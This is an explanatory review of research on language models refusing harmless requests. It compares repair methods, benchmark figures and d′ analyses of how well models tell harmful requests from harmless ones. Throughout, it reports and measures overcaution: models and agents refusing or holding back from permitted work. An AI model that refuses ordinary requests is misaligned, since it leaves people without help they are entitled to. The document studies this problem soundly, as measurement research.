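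The repairs differed considerably in how well they reduced false refusals without increasing harmful compliance. Rephrasing raised *d′* in all four models, because it removed most of the remaining false refusals and raised harmful compliance by only 1.5 to 4.2 points. The language model that did the rephrasing may also have softened some harmful prompts, which would make the added compliance less serious than it appears. Reducing attention mostly raised the threshold for refusing. With this repair, Llama 3 8B answered about 18 more of the 340 harmless prompts and 32 more of the 240 harmful ones, and *d′* fell slightly.

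All three repairs treat harmful and harmless prompts the same way. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Please refuse to answer me!* that such a fixed rule can't improve both error rates, and propose a method, AdaCD, that decides case by case. As the model writes its response, AdaCD compares the model's word choices with those it would make under a strong instruction to refuse. If the two agree closely, which is more common for harmful requests, AdaCD makes a refusal more likely. Otherwise it makes one less likely.

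The researchers tested AdaCD on Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They also tested two fixed versions, which shift every response in the same direction. These are averages over the three models, with *d′* again calculated from the published rates:

| Method | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 29.5 | 99.5 | 3.1 |
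| Always makes refusal more likely | 48.0 | 99.9 | 3.0 |
| Always makes refusal less likely | 14.8 | 97.5 | 3.0 |
| AdaCD | 19.2 | 99.6 | 3.5 |

The two fixed versions had very different refusal rates but almost the same *d′* as the original models, so they changed little except the threshold. AdaCD removed about a third of the false refusals and raised *d′*. Among these repairs, it is the clearest case of better discrimination without obviously worse handling of harmful requests.

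The claim that AdaCD leaves refusals of harmful requests intact has weaker support. Qi and colleagues report that these refusals rose by 0.13 points on average, though the rates in their main table give less than 0.1. Both averages weight three test sets equally, but judging by the published percentages, the sets appear to contain 520, 200 and 100 requests. If every request counts equally, the three models together failed to refuse 13 of 2,460 harmful requests without AdaCD and 21 with it. These numbers are small, and they don't show that AdaCD made the models safer.

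The harmful requests were also easy. Llama 3 8B refused more than 99% of them without any repair, but answered 65% of the harmful prompts that Yuan and colleagues used. The two teams used different prompts and different ways of judging responses, so the gap doesn't have a single explanation. Still, a test on which a model starts near 100% may not detect a loss on requests that are harder to recognise. Qi and colleagues also did not test models with 70 billion parameters or more.

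### What an alarming word contributes to correct refusals

A repair that makes a model discount an alarming word could lead to harmful compliance even if its threshold stays the same. The word may be what gets the model to refuse a harmful request that it otherwise understands poorly, for example one with unfamiliar technical terms or an indirect description of the aim. In this invented example, a model refuses when the evidence of harm adds up to more than 2:

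| Request containing the word | Evidence from the meaning | Evidence from the word | Total before the repair | Total after the word stops counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and clearly expressed | 4 | 3 | 7 (refuses) | 4 (refuses) |
| Harmful but poorly understood | 1 | 3 | 4 (refuses) | 1 (answers) |
| Harmless | 0 | 3 | 3 (refuses) | 0 (answers) |

After the repair, the model no longer refuses the harmless request, but it now answers the harmful request that it understood poorly. Similarly, image classifiers can lose the help that a shortcut happened to give them, and Khani and Liang's toxicity classifier missed abuse once it could no longer use identity terms.

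The comparison between classifiers and refusal training is still mostly an analogy. In the nearest direct test, Zhang and colleagues report that replacing one sensitive word lowered refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while a score for how harmful the responses were rose by at most 0.04. Single words therefore contribute to some correct refusals, at least in small open models. But the researchers changed the prompts, not the models, so the experiment doesn't show how much repairing a model would reduce that contribution.

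Lost support could explain the results from Yuan and colleagues, but so could a higher threshold for refusing. Researchers could separate the explanations by testing a repaired model on two sets of harmful requests, one with the discounted word and one without it. Loss of the word's support should reduce refusals only in the first set, while a higher threshold should reduce them in both.

Test sets can make this drawback hard to see. In XSTest, the harmless and harmful prompts have similar vocabulary by design, so an alarming word is weak evidence of which kind a prompt is. A model that understands the rest of the prompt should lose little accuracy by giving that word less weight. Outside the test, some words may be much more common in harmful requests than in harmless ones, and giving them less weight would remove useful evidence.

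### Does greater caution always cost more false refusals?

Many comparisons of finished models show that those which refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test set to measure this. One language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each as several harmless ones that models might still refuse. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. The test set contains 80,000 harmless requests, including a hard set of about 1,000, each refused by at least three of the largest or newest models. It also contains 600 harmful requests.

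The tests covered 32 models from eight families, with no system prompt. The rank correlation between refusals of harmful requests and refusals of the hard harmless ones was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Models that are about equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but differ in how readily they refuse, would produce this pattern. But the correlation compares models from different developers, so it doesn't show what happens when someone tries to reduce one model's false refusals.

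The hard set may also overstate the problem, because some of its "false" refusals could be correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that around 1.8% of the requests that pass the vote may be harmful, which would be more than 1,400 out of 80,000. The hard set consists of requests that several models refused, so harmful ones would be over-represented in it unless a later check removed them.

Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo came closer to fixing the problem. They refused 57.4%, then 38.4%, then 12.7% of the hard harmless set, but the researchers say this improvement seems to have come with answering more harmful requests. The last version refused only 62% of the harmful set, which gives a *d′* of about 1.4.

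They then gave this last version a system prompt telling it to be safe as well as helpful. Its refusal rate rose by around 35 points on harmful requests and 55 points on harmless ones, which would put the rates at about 97% and 68%. At those rates, *d′* is again about 1.4. The system prompt changed the refusal threshold a lot but barely changed how well the model told harmful requests from harmless ones. Mistral Large did better, with increases of around 20 points on harmful requests and 10 on harmless ones.

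Gupta and Tanwisuth found the same difference in a larger experiment. They tested 13 models with 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests and asking for clarification. They stated each priority in three ways: vaguely, explicitly, and explicitly with a rule for uncertain cases.

All 13 models had a lower threshold for refusing when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. This choice of priority explained about 29% of the variation in threshold that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in *d′*. Making the prompt more explicit also lowered the average threshold, from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, while *d′* stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. For a model with these average values, the more explicit prompts would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 75% to 80% and refusals of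 harmless ones from 4.6% to 5.8%.

The experiment may understate how well some models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because the researchers counted a response as a refusal only if the model declined without offering a concrete safe alternative. A model that declined a harmful request but suggested a safe alternative was therefore scored as if it had complied. Llama-3.1-8B classified the responses, and when a person checked 105 of them, the two agreed on 69%. Most disagreements were over such safe alternatives.

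### Newer models

Differences between models were much larger than the effects of system prompts. Ten open models answered the same 850 requests, 600 of them harmful:

| Model | *d′* |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.02 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.94 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.29 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 2.11 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 1.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 1.18 |
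| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.98 |

The top three are 2026 models, and two of them are less than half the size of the 2024 models from Qwen and Meta that come next. At a threshold that allows 5% false refusals, a model with a *d′* of 1.79 would refuse 56% of harmful requests, and one with a *d′* of 3.02 would refuse 92%. Newer models can therefore do better on both harmful and harmless requests. But they don't always, since the DeepSeek models from 2025 score lower than the older Llama models. The comparison also doesn't show which training methods caused the improvement.

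Some earlier models also got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In tests by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 and the last GPT-3.5 Turbo each refused around 12% of the hard harmless requests, but GPT-4 refused far more of the harmful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 44% of the hard harmless set, compared with 91% to 96% for the Claude 3 models, and the researchers still counted the Claude family among the safest. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, by contrast, was much safer than Gemini 1.0 Pro but refused 88% of the hard harmless set, up from 10%.

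Cui and colleagues found, as Meta had reported, that Llama 3 made fewer false refusals than earlier versions. They disagreed with Anthropic's announcement that Claude 3 had reduced its false refusals, because they found a higher rate than in other developers' models. They noted that Anthropic's later report on Claude 3.5 also showed a high rate for Claude 3.

The link between caution and false refusals persists in newer models. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which tests Gemini 3 among other models, reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between how often models refuse harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless borderline ones. Its ranking of models by false refusals agreed fairly well with OR-Bench's but not with XSTest's, which is another reason not to judge a repair by one test set.

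*AgentAbstain* (2026) gives figures for successive models on a related problem, whether an AI agent holds back from a task that it shouldn't carry out. These aren't refusals of harmful requests, but the researchers used the same two measures. From the published *d′* and threshold, one can work out roughly how often each model held back:

| Model | *d′* | Threshold | Held back when it should (%) | Held back when it should not (%) |
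|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.37 | 0.13 | 71 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 | 66 | 9 |
| DeepSeek, older | 1.27 | 0.49 | 56 | 13 |
| DeepSeek, newer | 1.32 | 0.76 | 46 | 8 |

Both developers' newer models were less likely to hold back unnecessarily. For DeepSeek, this was almost entirely because the threshold for holding back rose. GPT-5.5 discriminated better than GPT-5.4, but its threshold also rose, so it carried out slightly more of the tasks it should have left alone. Better discrimination doesn't guarantee that both error rates fall, because a developer can use the gain to make the model less cautious.

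Gupta and Tanwisuth measured a *d′* of 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5, the three proprietary models in their study. Because of the cost, they tested these models on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests instead of 850. The 28 requests that all 13 models answered included eight harmful ones, so a single different response under one system prompt would change the refusal rate on harmful requests by 12.5 points. The *d′* values are too uncertain to rank the three models against each other or against the open ones.
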